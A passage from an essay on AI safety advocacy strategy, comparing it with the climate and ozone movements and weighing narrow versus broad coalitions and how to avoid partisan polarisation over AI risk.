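He is less confident about this advice than about the rest. He doubts that any one organisation could have controlled the message, because activists on both sides could easily find a climate scientist willing to argue their case. Dunlap and colleagues were also sceptical of messaging. Common Dreams' *The Real Solution To Climate Polarization* (2016) describes their impatience with the idea that conservative-friendly language could close the gap.

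For AI, the distinction would mean separating estimates of the risk, such as a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, from policy demands, such as a pause. A Republican could then accept the estimate but prefer a different policy. Separating the two would not have stopped Trump from calling the danger a hoax, but it might make his claim appeal less to Republicans who mainly dislike a pause.

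### The case for a broader movement

Some campaigners think this caution would leave AI safety too weak to win. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, whose main concern is extinction, calls these worries "side roads" to the same destination.

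Extinction risk alone does seem to attract few activists. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people. These results are compatible with the American polls in which over 80% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk, because people can consider a danger serious without being willing to act on it.

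Leicht expects a popular movement to do more harm than good, because causes with wider support would take it over and legislators could satisfy it with laws that do little to prevent extinction. He also thinks the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws depended on senators believing that public opposition was genuine. If safety donors funded a movement, he argues, opponents could dismiss that opposition as manufactured. But David Sacks already dismisses it as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", even without such a movement.

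Leicht's alternative is narrower groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists. That fits the climate record fairly well, though breadth alone didn't make environmentalism partisan. It was a broad movement with support in both parties in the 1960s and 1970s, when much of it concerned local air and water. Heninger thinks local issues help avoid partisanship, because people often don't know which side their national party would take.

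AI safety groups' choice of allies therefore matters. Child-safety campaigns would bring in conservatives, and local fights over data centres have united voters who agree on little else. But a national campaign against data centres could tie AI risk to the environment, an issue on which the parties are already far apart.

### Does courting both parties weaken the demand?

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, criticises caution for a different reason. He devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan to take its warnings about superintelligence straight to politicians. He complains that most AI policy organisations worry too much about respectability, when most politicians and voters have never heard of the danger or of what it would take to prevent it.

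The 1992 climate convention supports his concern. Both parties in the Senate could accept it largely because it set no binding targets. Something similar may be happening with AI, since the stricter version of the FRONTIER Act has no Republican sponsor, unlike the original.

The ozone treaty is the exception, partly because American manufacturers preferred binding cuts for everyone to limits that only they would face. The AI companies that asked in September 2026 for rules covering the whole industry have a similar motive, which gives advocates a chance to win a strict law with votes from both parties.

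Advocates can also work with both parties without asking either for less. They could make the same demand of Hawley and Bernie Sanders, and accept that fewer politicians in either party will agree to it at first.
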